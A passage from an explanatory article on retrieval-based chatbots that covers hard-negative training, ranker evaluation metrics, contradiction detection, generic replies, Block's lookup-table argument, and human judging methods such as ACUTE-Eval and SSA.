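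The team also compared the scores of BERT rankers with people's ratings of 1,500 replies, most of which came from chatbots. On a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement, the ranker trained only on random negatives reached 0.30, the one with human-written negatives 0.35 and the one with keyword-generated negatives 0.38. The added negatives therefore also helped with replies that weren't designed to fool a ranker, though even the best agreement was weak. Rankers still tended to give low scores to indirect answers. For example, a person would understand "It is supposed to rain this week" as a likely no to "Will you join us for the concert?"

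### When a hard negative is a good reply

A builder can search the collection for hard negatives instead of writing them, by taking the replies that a retriever ranks highest and leaving out the original. But some of these may be good replies. In one of Penha and Hauff's examples, a user of the Ubuntu operating system asks when the next version, called Dapper, will be out, and says he thought it was coming that night. The original answer is "just kidding couple hours". One of the retrieved negatives warns that Dapper might be delayed, which is also a reasonable answer.

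Penha and Hauff read 90 negatives from each of three sources and counted how many were valid replies. They also trained bi-encoders with negatives from each source and measured how often the original reply was among the first ten results from the whole bank.

| Source of negatives | Valid replies among 90 | Stack Exchange sites | Microsoft support forum | Ubuntu chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 30.7% | 38.7% | 12.8% |
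| Top ten from BM25 | 6 | 27.1% | 31.6% | 8.7% |
| Top ten from a bi-encoder | 30 | 14.6% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| Ranks 91 to 100 from a bi-encoder | not counted | 31.6% | 39.7% | 10.7% |

Models trained on negatives from better retrievers performed worse. A third of the bi-encoder's top choices were valid replies, so training taught the model to reject good answers. Most of the damage went away when the negatives came from the candidates ranked 91 to 100, which are still related to the context but less likely to answer it. Even so, models trained on these negatives scored only a point higher than models trained on random ones on two collections, and lower on the third.

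The count of valid replies is rough, because the 90 negatives from each source came from only nine contexts. The experiment also trained retrievers, which have to separate a few good replies from a bank that is mostly off topic, so random negatives resemble their actual work. A ranker scores only the short list, so it can gain more from hard negatives if the builder can keep out false negatives.

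A generated negative may also turn out to be a good reply. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning*, gave a generative model a garbled version of the context, so that its replies would be fluent and related but wrong, and then filtered out any that still fitted. *Pneg* (2022) prompted a large language model with a few human-written wrong replies to produce more in the same style. Both papers report better rankers. But when Penha and Hauff used the normal replies of two chatbots as negatives, their retriever did worse than with random negatives in five of six comparisons.

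### Negatives that people have checked

The most reliable way to find out whether a reply is wrong is to have a person judge it. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues at Amazon used human judgments to label replies from conversations between their voice assistant and real users. For each turn, they collected the replies proposed by the assistant's templates and several neural generators, five or six on average. Annotators then marked every reply that was relevant and didn't contradict what the assistant had said before. This produced about 96,000 labeled replies for training and 9,300 for testing.

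The team trained the same BERT cross-encoder on six versions of the data. The scores measure how often the model's top-ranked reply was one the annotators had accepted.

| Accepted replies per turn | Negatives | First choice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Checked by people | 65.9% |
| One | Checked by people | 62.8% |
| One | Similar in meaning to the accepted reply | 53.3% |
| One | Gap-filled, by Gupta's method | 53.2% |
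| One | Random, half of them from the same conversation | 50.6% |
| One | Random, from other conversations | 48.8% |

In the test turns that had any acceptable reply, choosing a candidate at random would have succeeded roughly 39 percent of the time. Training with random negatives raised the ranker's success rate only about ten points above that. Automatic hard negatives added up to five points, and human checking added nearly ten more.

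Part of the lead comes from the set-up. Unlike the other negatives, the checked negatives came from the same generators as the test replies. There were also almost twice as many checked negatives as random ones, although when Hedayatnia's team tried other numbers of random negatives, performance eventually declined, which they attributed to false negatives. The gain from keeping all the accepted replies is less certain, because it was only three points, while the result for one accepted reply varied by about five points depending on which reply the team sampled.

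In these examples, the ranker trained on checked data followed the conversation better than the one trained on random negatives, but it still made mistakes. When a user said he liked rock and his favorite band was the Arctic Monkeys, the ranker trained on random negatives chose a reply that asked who his favorite artist was, while the one trained on checked data chose a reply that asked for his favorite rock song. But when the assistant asked another user about the last movie he had liked and he answered "i don't remember", the ranker trained on checked data chose a reply that began "i don't know this movie."

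### Learning from upvotes

A reply can fit the context and still be dull, but a ranker trained only to recognize the original reply doesn't directly learn to detect dullness. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, looked for this information in Reddit feedback. For each comment, they recorded upvotes minus downvotes, the number of direct replies, and the length of the longest chain of replies below it.

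Raw vote counts are misleading because a dull comment in a busy forum can collect more votes than a good one in a quiet forum, and early comments get more attention than late ones. So the team compared only pairs of replies to the same comment that were posted within an hour of each other and had a clear gap between their scores. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could never count as the better one. This left 133 million pairs, on which the team trained a set of rankers called DialogRPT. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, with the less popular reply as the single negative. Developers of large language models now often use this two-reply loss to train reward models on answers that people have compared.

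Both comments in a pair reply to the same context, so they rarely differ in topic. On new pairs, the rankers picked the comment with more direct replies 75 percent of the time, the one with the longer chain of replies 70 percent and the one with more upvotes 68 percent. Guessing from length alone was right 53 to 60 percent of the time. For the comment "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), the upvote ranker scored "Me too!" at 0.17 and an offer of a free textbook at 0.61. The chain ranker scored "Can you tell me how it works?" highest, at 0.70.

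These rankers had the opposite weakness to those trained on random negatives. The upvote ranker picked a real reply over a random one only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance, because its training data contained almost no off-topic replies. A DialogRPT model trained on random negatives did so 84 percent of the time. But it picked a human reply over one that a generative model had written for the same context only 41 percent of the time. The generated replies were on topic, and this model had learned to score on-topic replies highly.

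Gao's team therefore multiplied two scores, one for how human-like a reply was and one for how popular it was likely to be. They tested this on 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, with five people judging each pair. The popularity score alone agreed with the judges' preference 63 percent of the time, and the combined score 79 percent. Within the popularity score, the fitted weights were 1.0 for upvotes, 0.48 for the length of the chain and −0.50 for the number of direct replies. The negative weight makes sense for a conversation between two people, because a post that draws many direct replies on a forum, such as "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?", can be odd to say to one person.

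Reddit users' preferences don't transfer well to every chatbot. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran all five published DialogRPT rankers on their own test without further training. The best, at 48 percent, was the one that had learned to tell human replies from random ones. The three popularity rankers did worse, but the annotators judged only whether a reply was appropriate, not whether it was interesting. After training on the checked data, the best of the five reached 65 percent. *Proto* (2021) describes a chatbot that chooses among replies from several sources. It used DialogRPT's human-likeness score but not its popularity scores.

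### What R@1/20 says about a whole bank

*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) reports that a poly-encoder with 256 million parameters scored 88.55 percent for R@1/20 on ConvAI2. In this test, the model picks the correct reply from a set that includes only 19 wrong ones, all random. The full ConvAI2 bank has more than 100,000 replies, so the score doesn't show that the bot would say the right thing nearly nine times out of ten.

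A simplified model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each random rival has the same probability q of scoring higher than the original reply, independently of the others. The ranker succeeds only if all 19 fail, so

(1 − q)¹⁹ = 0.8855, which gives q ≈ 0.0064

Even when each rival reply has only a 0.64 percent chance (q) of scoring higher than the original, the probability that the ranker puts the original first among 100 candidates is (1 − q)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.53. With 1,000 candidates, it falls to about 0.002. In a bank of 100,000, about 640 replies would score higher than the original.

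This is too harsh, because q isn't the same for every context. If the user asks about a particular museum and the original reply names it, almost nothing else in the bank can compete. If the user types "ok", thousands of replies can. Suppose instead that no random rival ever wins in 85 percent of contexts, while each has a 7.3 percent chance in the rest. The score with 20 candidates is the same, but the others are very different:

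| Candidates | Same q in every context | 85% easy contexts, 15% hard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.55% | 88.55% |
| 100 | 53% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 85% |

If difficulty varies at all, the results for larger numbers of candidates are higher than those in the middle column, so 53 percent is the lowest score this ranker could have among 100 random candidates. The highest is 88.55 percent. The published figure is consistent with any score in that range and gives almost no information about performance on a full bank. In the full-bank tests by Penha and Hauff, the best bi-encoders ranked the original reply first only 5 to 17 percent of the time, though those tests used help forums instead of chitchat.

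R@1 also depends on the data. Roller's team tested poly-encoders of the same size on three other collections with 100 candidates each. They scored 91.70 percent on Wizard of Wikipedia, in which people discuss a set topic, and 62.67 percent on Empathetic Dialogues, in which one person describes an emotional situation and the other listens. The scores probably differ because a sentence of sympathy fits many more conversations than a sentence about toga parties does. A ranker can therefore score higher among 100 candidates on one collection than among 20 on another, so R@1 scores are comparable only if both the data and the number of candidates match.

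Rankers also score higher when their training data comes from the same collection as the test. The DialogRPT model that Gao and colleagues trained on Reddit with random negatives scored 47.9 percent on Persona-Chat with 20 candidates, because its training data did not include that collection. Poly-encoders trained on ConvAI2, which comes from the same source as Persona-Chat, scored well over 80 percent.

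### More than one right answer

Even a test on the full bank would underrate a ranker if only the original reply counted as correct. Suppose the bank holds the original and 49 other replies that suit the context equally well. A ranker that always chose one of these 50 would never make a mistake, but it would score only about 2 percent because it couldn't tell which one the person had sent. Testing the original against 19 random replies mostly avoids this problem, since they seldom include another good one, but a ranker can then score well by doing little more than detecting the topic.

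Some tests accept more than one reply. *Sequential Neural Networks for Noetic End-to-End Response Selection* (2020) describes the seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge, a competition with five versions of the task. One version also accepted paraphrases of the original reply. That is fairer when a ranker picks "I have printed it" instead of "It's printed", but the test still rejects a suitable reply with a different meaning. In another version, the ranker had to choose from 120,000 sentences, and in a third the correct reply might be missing from the list.

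For other tests, people judge the candidates, as they did for Douban. The Kakao test that Whang and colleagues used has about nine candidates per context, taken from Korean social media, and more than one is often acceptable. Plain BERT ranked an acceptable reply first 55.5 percent of the time, and adding the three training exercises raised this to 60.6 percent. On a second version, for which annotators built grammatically correct conversations, the exercises raised it from 64.8 to 71.6 percent. The exercises added only 2.3 points for the same model on the ordinary Ubuntu test, where only one reply counts as correct.

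When a conversation has several acceptable replies, the score also depends on how the test counts success. The Sequential Matching Network's first choice on the Douban data was acceptable 39.7 percent of the time, but Whang's team list its R@1 as 23.3 percent. R@1 divides by the number of acceptable replies, so if three candidates are acceptable, a correct first choice counts as a third of a point. Even a perfect ranker can't reach 100 percent for R@1 on such a test.

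Human judgments have their own limits. When Gupta and colleagues had people rate 200 replies, half chosen by a poly-encoder and half written by people, the raters agreed only moderately. The labels also cover only the candidates the annotators saw. If the builder enlarges the bank or replaces the retriever, the ranker will score replies that nobody has judged, and the test won't be accurate again until someone labels them.

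## Why the replies are fluent but shallow

A retrieve-and-rank chatbot is fluent because a person wrote every sentence it sends. As late as 2020, Huang and colleagues contrasted these fluent, grammatical replies with the output of generative models, which was often ungrammatical or irrelevant.

But only the individual sentences are fluent. The person who first typed "Oh no, how far did you get?" was replying to a story about a hike and had understood it. When the bot sends that line to a new user, it sounds just as attentive, but the program has only found that the line scores well. The user can therefore learn little from a good reply about how much of the conversation the program took into account. Bad replies are more informative because most can be traced to a particular part of the design.

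### Wrong details

Ji and colleagues published several failures from their Weibo system, including the reply "I wish I can attend Prof. Li's course" to the post about Professor Wang's course. In another, a user posted about an exhibition of fine china at the National Palace Museum in Taipei. The system's reply praised "this drawing" and added that the museum was full of national treasures. In both cases, changing one word would have made the reply suitable.

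The ranker is also partly responsible, because it put these replies first. The museum's name is rare, so matching it helps the ranker find relevant replies, but it also raises their scores so much that one wrong noun makes little difference.

A builder could add a rule that rejects any candidate naming a person who hasn't come up in the conversation. That would stop the reply about Professor Li, but not the one about the drawing, which contains no wrong name. It would also reject good replies that bring in a new name, such as a film recommendation. When the rule rejects the best match, the bot often has only a vaguer reply to send.

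### Right topic, wrong logic

Some replies from the Weibo system had the right details but made no sense. A user wrote that he had checked and that Wang Fengyi was not his maternal grandfather, although the two men had done similar good deeds and shared a nickname. The system replied, "Wow, Wang Fengyi is your maternal grandfather." In another post, a user announced a new phone and mentioned that a version for the China Mobile network would follow. The system replied with a question about whether there would be a version for China Mobile.

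TF-IDF gives common words low weights, even words like "not" that can reverse a sentence's meaning. Suppose "Wang Fengyi" has a weight of 5 and "maternal grandfather" a weight of 4, while "not", which occurs in about a fifth of all messages, has a weight of 0.7. Ignoring other words, if a post contains all three terms and a reply contains only the first two, their cosine similarity is 0.99, so the missing "not" lowers the reply's score by less than one percent.

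Neural rankers made the same kind of mistake. In a conversation from Douban, someone refuses to buy running shoes online because they are fakes made in Qingdao. The other person asks if that is the only reason. Two networks that Wu and colleagues built both ranked this reply first: "It is not a fake. I just worry about the date of manufacture." It answers the question, but it contradicts what the same speaker said two turns earlier. The researchers attributed this to their networks matching meaning without accounting for logic or attitude. Training on random negatives does little to teach a ranker either of these.

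### One speaker, many authors

The shoe reply contradicted a line in a conversation between two people. A chatbot that draws on thousands of authors will also contradict itself, even if it responds well to each message, and this becomes more likely as the conversation gets longer. Suppose that two random statements from the bank about the speaker's life have a 2 percent chance of conflicting. After ten such statements, the next has an 18 percent chance of contradicting at least one of them. After thirty, the chance is 45 percent.

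Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, built a filter for contradictory replies. It uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators reduced each sentence of the personas (character descriptions) in the Persona-Chat dataset to a three-part fact, such as (I, have pet, dog), and a program linked many lines of dialogue to these facts. Sentences that shared a fact were labeled as agreeing, and sentences with conflicting facts, such as "I'm short" and "I'm tall", as contradicting. This gave the team about 310,000 labeled pairs to train a classifier.

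The classifier compares each candidate reply with every sentence of the bot's persona, and the system then lowers the scores of those that conflict:

s′ᵢ = sᵢ − λ(s₁ − sₖ)cᵢ

Here sᵢ is the ranker's score for candidate i, s₁ is the highest score and sₖ is the k-th highest. If the classifier finds no conflict, cᵢ is zero; otherwise, cᵢ is the classifier's confidence that there is one. With the team's settings, λ = 1 and k = 10, a top candidate's score drops to that of the tenth if the classifier is fully confident that it conflicts.

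In one example, the bot's persona loves country music, but the ranker's top two replies, with scores of 0.261 and 0.203, both express dislike of it. The classifier gives each at least a 98 percent probability of conflicting with the persona, so both drop in the ranking and the third reply, "do you like country music?", moves to the top.

The team tested the filter on sets of 31 candidates: the original reply, ten that agreed with the persona, ten that contradicted it, and ten random ones.

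| Subject of the replies | Contradiction ranked first, before | After | Original reply ranked first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker has | 32.5% | 9.0% | 30.2% | 37.3% |
| What the speaker likes | 17.6% | 4.1% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| The speaker's attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% | 35.2% | 36.4% |

These tests overstate how well the filter works, because the team built the contradictions from the same three-part facts they used to train it. In 100 live chats with each version of the bot, people marked 23 percent of the unfiltered bot's lines as contradictions and 19 percent of the filtered bot's. After the team adjusted for strict and lenient raters, the figures were 25 and 16 percent, with standard deviations of 8 and 6 points, so the true gain could be small.

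The filter also checks only the persona. If the persona doesn't mention children and the bot says it is a stay-at-home mom, the filter won't stop it from later saying it has no kids. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, recorded this exchange between a person and a chatbot. Their detector compares a new line with the bot's own earlier lines. To train it, they had crowd workers continue existing conversations so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said. This produced 17,713 contradictory conversations, and the team added a similar number of ordinary ones.

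They compared two ways of using a transformer called RoBERTa as the detector. In the first, it received the whole conversation as one text. In the second, it received the new line paired with each of the speaker's earlier lines in turn, and the highest probability of a contradiction counted:

P = max over i of f(uᵢ, uₙ)

where uₙ is the new line, each uᵢ is an earlier line by the same speaker, and f is the detector's output. The first method was more accurate on conversations written by the crowd workers, at 96.9 percent to 93.2. On conversations between people and bots, it was right only 70.0 percent of the time, while the pairwise method was right 84.7 percent of the time. When the team deleted the earlier lines that made the last one a contradiction, the whole-conversation detector still reported a contradiction in about two-thirds of cases. It had learned what lines written to be contradictory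 tend to look like.

Half of the conversations in those tests contained a contradiction, but contradictions are much rarer in real use. Among 8,933 lines from the raw chats with bots, only 381 were contradictions, even though the team had told some of the workers to provoke them. The pairwise detector caught 74 percent of these, or about 283, but also flagged about 900 lines that were fine. Roughly three out of four alarms were therefore false, although the detector wrongly flagged only about one good line in ten. A retrieval bot can tolerate false alarms fairly well because, if the filter rejects a good candidate, the bot can send the next one, which may be nearly as good.

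The missed contradictions matter more. Nie's team also used the detector to choose among 40 replies that the generative chatbot BlenderBot had written for each context. Half of the test contexts were ones where BlenderBot had contradicted itself. The detector flagged only 1.1 percent of the chosen replies, but people found contradictions in 25.6 percent, down from 31.8 percent without the detector. Choosing the reply that the detector rates least contradictory also favors contradictions it can't detect. The same would happen with candidates from a reply bank.

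*MoCoRP* (2025) reports that later work on persona consistency has used such data in other ways. One system added it to the model's training to make contradictory replies less likely, and another stored what it had learned about agreement between sentences in a separate memory. This suits generative models, which can learn to write something else, whereas a retrieval bot also needs a consistent reply in its bank.

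### Drawing conclusions from several turns

A ranker often has to work something out to choose the right reply. *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) contains 8,860 questions about what someone would say next, which annotators adapted from English listening exams for Chinese high-school students. Each question has four candidate replies that are all on topic, but only one makes sense. In one conversation, a speaker says that it is 5 p.m. and that New York is six hours behind. The right reply gives the time in New York as 11 a.m., and a wrong one says that New York is five hours ahead and that it is 11 p.m. there.

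The annotators put words from the conversation into the wrong replies so that word matching wouldn't help. On average, about a tenth of a reply's words also occur in the conversation, whether the reply is right or wrong. The next table shows how often each method chose correctly. The last column is for a second version, MuTual-plus, in which a stock phrase such as "Could you repeat that?" replaces one of the four candidates.

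| Method | Year | MuTual | MuTual-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| TF-IDF | 2020 | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| Sequential Matching Network | 2020 | 29.9% | 26.5% |
| BERT | 2020 | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| RoBERTa | 2020 | 71.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 2024 | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| PathReasoner | 2024 | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| People | 2020 | 93.8% | 93.0% |

The Sequential Matching Network, which had done well on the Ubuntu chats, did little better than guessing. Comparing words and phrases no longer helped much, because the wrong replies were all on topic.

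The 2024 figures come from *PathReasoner* (2024). Its plain RoBERTa-Large baseline already had most of the improvement since 2020, and the paper's proposed method added only 1.5 points.

RoBERTa's scores also overstate how much it used the conversation. When Cui's team removed the context, two versions of the model still chose correctly 43.7 and 47.7 percent of the time, well above chance, so some of the right replies must have been recognizable on their own. Shuffling the turns lowered one version's score by only 3.8 points, so either the questions seldom depend on the order of the turns or the model made little use of it. RoBERTa scored nearly as well on contexts of more than six turns (71.2 percent) as on those of two (73.1 percent), so the difficulty lay in the reasoning rather than the length.

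Large language models can solve much harder problems than working out a time difference, but they can be less accurate in a conversation. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) tested models on the same tasks in a plain form and inside a dialogue. On a task about ticket prices, Mistral Small 24B scored 0.88 on the plain version and 0.30 in the dialogue, and Qwen3 30B fell from 0.91 to 0.25. Both are fairly small models. Spreading the plain task over several turns lowered their scores much less, to 0.79 and 0.64.

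A better ranker solves only part of this problem for a retrieval chatbot. MuTual always includes a sensible reply among the candidates, but a chatbot's reply bank may not contain one that states the right conclusion for a particular conversation. Even if the ranker could infer that it is 11 a.m. in New York, the chatbot couldn't say so unless the bank already contained that reply.

### Why generic replies win

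When the right specific reply is missing, a generic one often scores best. Suppose a user types "I finally did it" and the earlier turns leave it equally likely that this refers to a marathon, an exam or a resignation. "How do your legs feel?" suits only the marathon, so it has a one-in-three chance of being right, while "Well done!" suits all three. A ranker that estimates how likely people are to accept a reply should choose "Well done!", and that choice would be correct. But the ranker faces this choice at almost every turn, because the user's meaning is seldom certain and the bank seldom has an exact answer. Huang and colleagues point out that people also often give safe, bland answers when they haven't understood someone but have to respond.

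The usual correction asks how much more likely a reply is in this context than in general. For generative models, Huang's team describes a method that scores candidates by their mutual information with the context. A common form of the score is:

score(Y) = log P(Y | X) − λ log P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of reply Y given the context X, P(Y) is its probability in any conversation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 in this context and 0.01 in general, while "Did you beat your brother's time?" has a probability of 0.001 in this context and 0.00001 in general. The generic reply is 20 times as likely as the specific one in this context, but it is only twice as likely as usual, while the specific one is 100 times as likely as usual. With natural logarithms and λ = 1, the generic reply scores 0.7 and the specific one scores 4.6. With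 λ = 0 there is no penalty, and the generic reply scores higher. Another method that Huang's team describes gives extra probability to rare words.

Some rankers don't need this correction. Henderson's team at Google used a training method that already discouraged common replies, so they added a multiple of log P(Y) to the score instead of subtracting it. The bias toward blandness is stronger in rankers that learn from people's judgments of what is acceptable, because people rarely reject replies like "That's great!"

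Penalizing generic replies too heavily is also harmful. In about a quarter of the MuTual-plus questions, a stock phrase asking the other person to repeat themselves has replaced the right reply and is the best choice left. In the rest, it is a wrong answer. A ranker therefore has to judge whether any of the other candidates is good before it can score the generic one.

The results fit this. On the original MuTual, scoring the four candidates together was not consistently better than scoring them separately. On MuTual-plus, scoring them together raised BERT from 51.4 to 58.0 percent and RoBERTa from 62.6 to 64.3. But the advantage depended on training with stock phrases. When Cui and colleagues trained the models on the original questions and tested them on MuTual-plus, the version that scored candidates together fell to 40.2 percent and the one that scored them separately to 55.8. The scores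 alone don't show whether the models chose the stock phrases too often or too rarely.

### Counting conversations

A larger bank should contain more specific replies, but the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If a user could plausibly say any of 20 things at each turn, and the bot always gives the same reply in the same context, there are 20 possible contexts after one message, 400 after two, and 20ⁿ after n.

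| User messages so far | Possible contexts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 million |
| 7 | 1.28 billion |
| 10 | about 10 trillion |

If each message has 20 plausible replies, a low estimate for chitchat, Cleverbot's 279 million stored interactions could in principle cover every context up to the sixth message, provided none were duplicates, but not the seventh. To cover every context after ten messages, everyone on Earth would have to hold more than 1,200 conversations, with no two alike. Doubling the number of stored interactions barely helps, because covering one more message requires 20 times as many.

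The bot doesn't need a separate reply for every context, because one reply can fit many. "Oh no, how far did you get?" suits thousands of conversations about hikes, whatever the user said earlier about work or dinner. The number of replies needed depends on how many details each one has to fit at once. If a reply only has to fit the latest message, 20 replies are enough. If it also has to fit two earlier messages, the bank may need 8,000, and each further detail multiplies that number by 20. Replies that fit one or two details are therefore easy to find, but replies that fit five are nearly always missing.

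This also explains why a bot can seem good at first and then stop following the conversation. Early on, its replies have few details to fit. Later, it has to ignore most of the details that have accumulated or send a reply that would fit any conversation.

### What more data would fix

A bigger bank is the right remedy when a reply on a popular subject is missing, because somebody has probably written one. It helps less with wrong details as the number of possible details grows. To answer posts about a professor's course, with 100 common surnames and 50 subjects, the bank would need 5,000 versions of the same envious sentence. A growing bank would soon include the common combinations but not the rare ones, and Huang and colleagues conclude that no bank is large enough for open-ended conversation.

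Broken logic has a different cause. The bank probably held several replies that suited the post about Wang Fengyi, and the ranker chose the wrong one. Adding sentences gives the ranker more chances to make this mistake, because a larger bank contains more replies that match the topic but get the facts backwards. More training data of the right kind helps, especially on-topic replies that people have marked as wrong. Scores on MuTual rose from 71 to 89 percent with the same type of candidate list, so the rankers could improve without any new replies.

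Adding replies to the bank does not reduce contradictions about the speaker, and may increase them if the new replies come from new authors. A bank written by one person could be large enough, since someone who typed 100 messages a day for ten years would produce 365,000, as many as some real banks hold. But it would cover far fewer subjects, and it would still contain contradictions because people change jobs, move and break up in ten years. A consistency filter is more practical, though with a detector as fallible as the one Nie's team built, it would still miss many contradictions.

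Adding better replies to the bank would make generic ones less frequent only if the ranker could identify the better ones. Otherwise, it would still give the safest reply the highest score.

No amount of data can guarantee a stored reply that fits many details at once, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than any collection of real conversations. When no stored reply fits, the system has to write a new sentence or at least change an old one.

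### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a sensible reply stored for every possible conversation of up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of such conversations is finite, and a large team of programmers could in principle write them all down. When the user types a line, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and sends its next line. When the user answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on.

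This machine matches the whole conversation, and a programmer has checked that each continuation makes sense, so unlike the Weibo system, it would never mention the wrong professor or contradict itself. It needs no ranker, and in an hour of typed conversation it would be indistinguishable from a person.

Block concluded that his imagined machine would have no more intelligence of its own than a toaster, even though it could respond sensibly to whatever someone said. All the intelligence in its replies would be that of its programmers. He used this to argue against the view, derived from Alan Turing's test, that being intelligent simply means being able to respond sensibly. He held that whether a reply is intelligent depends on the process that produced it, a position he called psychologism.

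The most common objection is that the machine couldn't exist. With 20 possible messages per turn and 60 turns in an hour, the table would need about 10⁷⁸ entries, roughly one for every hundred atoms in the observable universe. Block accepted this, but his argument was about what the word "intelligence" means, so the machine only had to be logically possible.

Daniel Dennett drew a different conclusion from the numbers in *Can Machines Think?* (1985). Since no real machine could pass a long, unrestricted test by looking up its replies, one that did pass would have to be doing something cleverer, so the test is still good evidence of intelligence. Stuart Shieber made this argument more precise in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He estimated the longest conversation that a lookup table could handle within the physical limits of the universe, and found it too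 short to count as a Turing test. Neither argument refutes Block's claim about definitions, but they show that the difference between defining intelligence and finding evidence of it has no practical effect in a long test.

Another objection is that Block's argument would apply to any computer program, since its intelligence could be credited to the people who wrote it. Block answered that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would use them in cases its programmers hadn't thought of. The machine he imagined never meets such a case, because its programmers have thought of everything in advance.

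Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005) that the machine isn't intelligent. He argued that the reason is a flaw in its linguistic behavior, not its inner workings, so a behaviorist can reach the same conclusion without examining how it works.

Retrieve-and-rank chatbots fall between Block's machine and the kind of program he contrasted it with. People wrote their sentences in advance for other conversations, and the program's only contribution to a reply is selecting a sentence that also suits the current one. This selection is more general than lookup because the ranker handles contexts that no one has recorded. How much the ranker contributes is hard to judge from a short chat. Under the assumptions above, five messages lead to only 3.2 million contexts, which a large bank could cover with very little ranking, so a bot that does well for five messages may be doing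 little more than lookup.

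## Retrieval compared with generation in human tests

R@1 can't compare a retrieval chatbot with a generative one, because a generative model has no list of candidates to rank. Researchers can score both by counting the words a reply shares with the original human reply, but these scores agree poorly with people's opinions, because a question like "What are you doing tonight?" has many good answers that share almost no words. Researchers therefore have to ask people to judge the replies, and which kind of chatbot does better has often depended on how they ask.

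### How people judge a chatbot

In the simplest test, a person chats with a bot and then rates it. The ConvAI2 competition of 2018 collected 100 conversations for each of nine systems and asked each person "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. But people use the scale differently, and they judge later bots against the first one they meet. This makes ratings from different studies hard to compare, and even within one study, variation between raters can hide a small difference between bots.

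*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) replaces the rating with a choice between two bots. A judge sees two complete conversations side by side, one with each bot, and ignores the human lines. The judge then picks a bot to answer a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Because judges read whole conversations, they can penalize a bot that keeps repeating itself, a flaw they would miss if they compared single replies.

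The wording of the question affects how often judges agree. Li's team tested 13 versions on pairs in which a person was clearly better than a weak bot. When they asked which speaker was more interesting, using the best phrasing, 86.7 percent of judges gave the same answer. When they asked which was more boring to talk to, only 69.6 percent did. They also had every judge start by comparing a person with a weak bot, and threw out the answers of anyone who chose the bot.

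The result is the percentage of comparisons each bot wins, and small margins mean little. With 100 comparisons, two equally good bots would split 60–40 or wider almost 6 percent of the time by chance. To save money, researchers can also have each bot talk to itself instead of to a person, a method called self-chat, so that people only have to judge the conversations.

A third measure scores each reply separately. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked judges whether a reply makes sense in its context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis," the answer "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while an answer that mentions Roger Federer is both. The sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA, is the mean of the two shares:

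SSA = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

To show why a chatbot should be scored on both sensibleness and specificity, the team built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a generative model. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA, the average of the two scores, was 35 percent. DialoGPT's replies were specific 39 percent of the time, which gave it an SSA of 51 percent.

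This scoring heavily penalizes the typical mistakes of a retrieval chatbot. A reply that doesn't make sense automatically counts as not specific, so a sentence about the right topic but the wrong professor scores zero on both questions. SSA also doesn't measure many qualities of a conversation, including empathy and whether anyone enjoyed the chat. Judges agreed with each other 76 percent of the time on sensibleness and 66 percent on specificity.

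### Retrieval ahead, narrowly

In 2019 Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots that had played characters from the Persona-Chat collection in conversations with people. One was the poly-encoder described earlier, pretrained on Reddit. The table shows the share of judges who preferred the poly-encoder to each of the others for a long conversation.

| Rival | How it replies | Share preferring the poly-encoder |
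|---|---|---|
| Generator tuned to avoid repetition | Generates | 69% |
| Generator tuned to ask questions | Generates | 62% |
| Key-value memory network | Retrieves, no pretraining | 61% |
| Hugging Face's entry to ConvAI2 | Generates, pretrained | 57% |
| Generator tuned to be interesting | Generates | 54% |
| Lost in Conversation, the ConvAI2 winner | Generates, pretrained | 53% |
| A person | | 47% |

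The poly-encoder beat every generative model, which surprised the researchers, since nearly all of the 23 ConvAI2 entrants had built generators. But it beat the competition's winner by only 53 to 47, and some of the same researchers later called the two comparable. The other retrieval system, the memory network, finished second to last. Pretraining therefore probably mattered at least as much as the choice between retrieving and generating.

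Retrieval won more clearly in chats about the set topics of Wizard of Wikipedia. The retrieval system beat the generative one 79 to 21 when neither could look anything up, and 63 to 37 when both could use sentences from Wikipedia. The retrieval system without Wikipedia was level with people, at 52 to 48. But in the original study, where people rated the partner they had just talked to, humans scored 1.2 points higher than either retrieval system. The results may differ because someone reading a transcript can miss what bothered the person in the conversation.

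### Meena and the older chatbots

The generators in these tests were small by later standards. Early in 2020 Adiwardana and colleagues at Google presented Meena, a generative model with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. To score Meena, the team had people chat with it about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns, then had judges label each of its replies. They scored several public chatbots, and people talking to each other, in the same way.

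| Speaker | How it replies | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena, full version | Generates | | | 79% |
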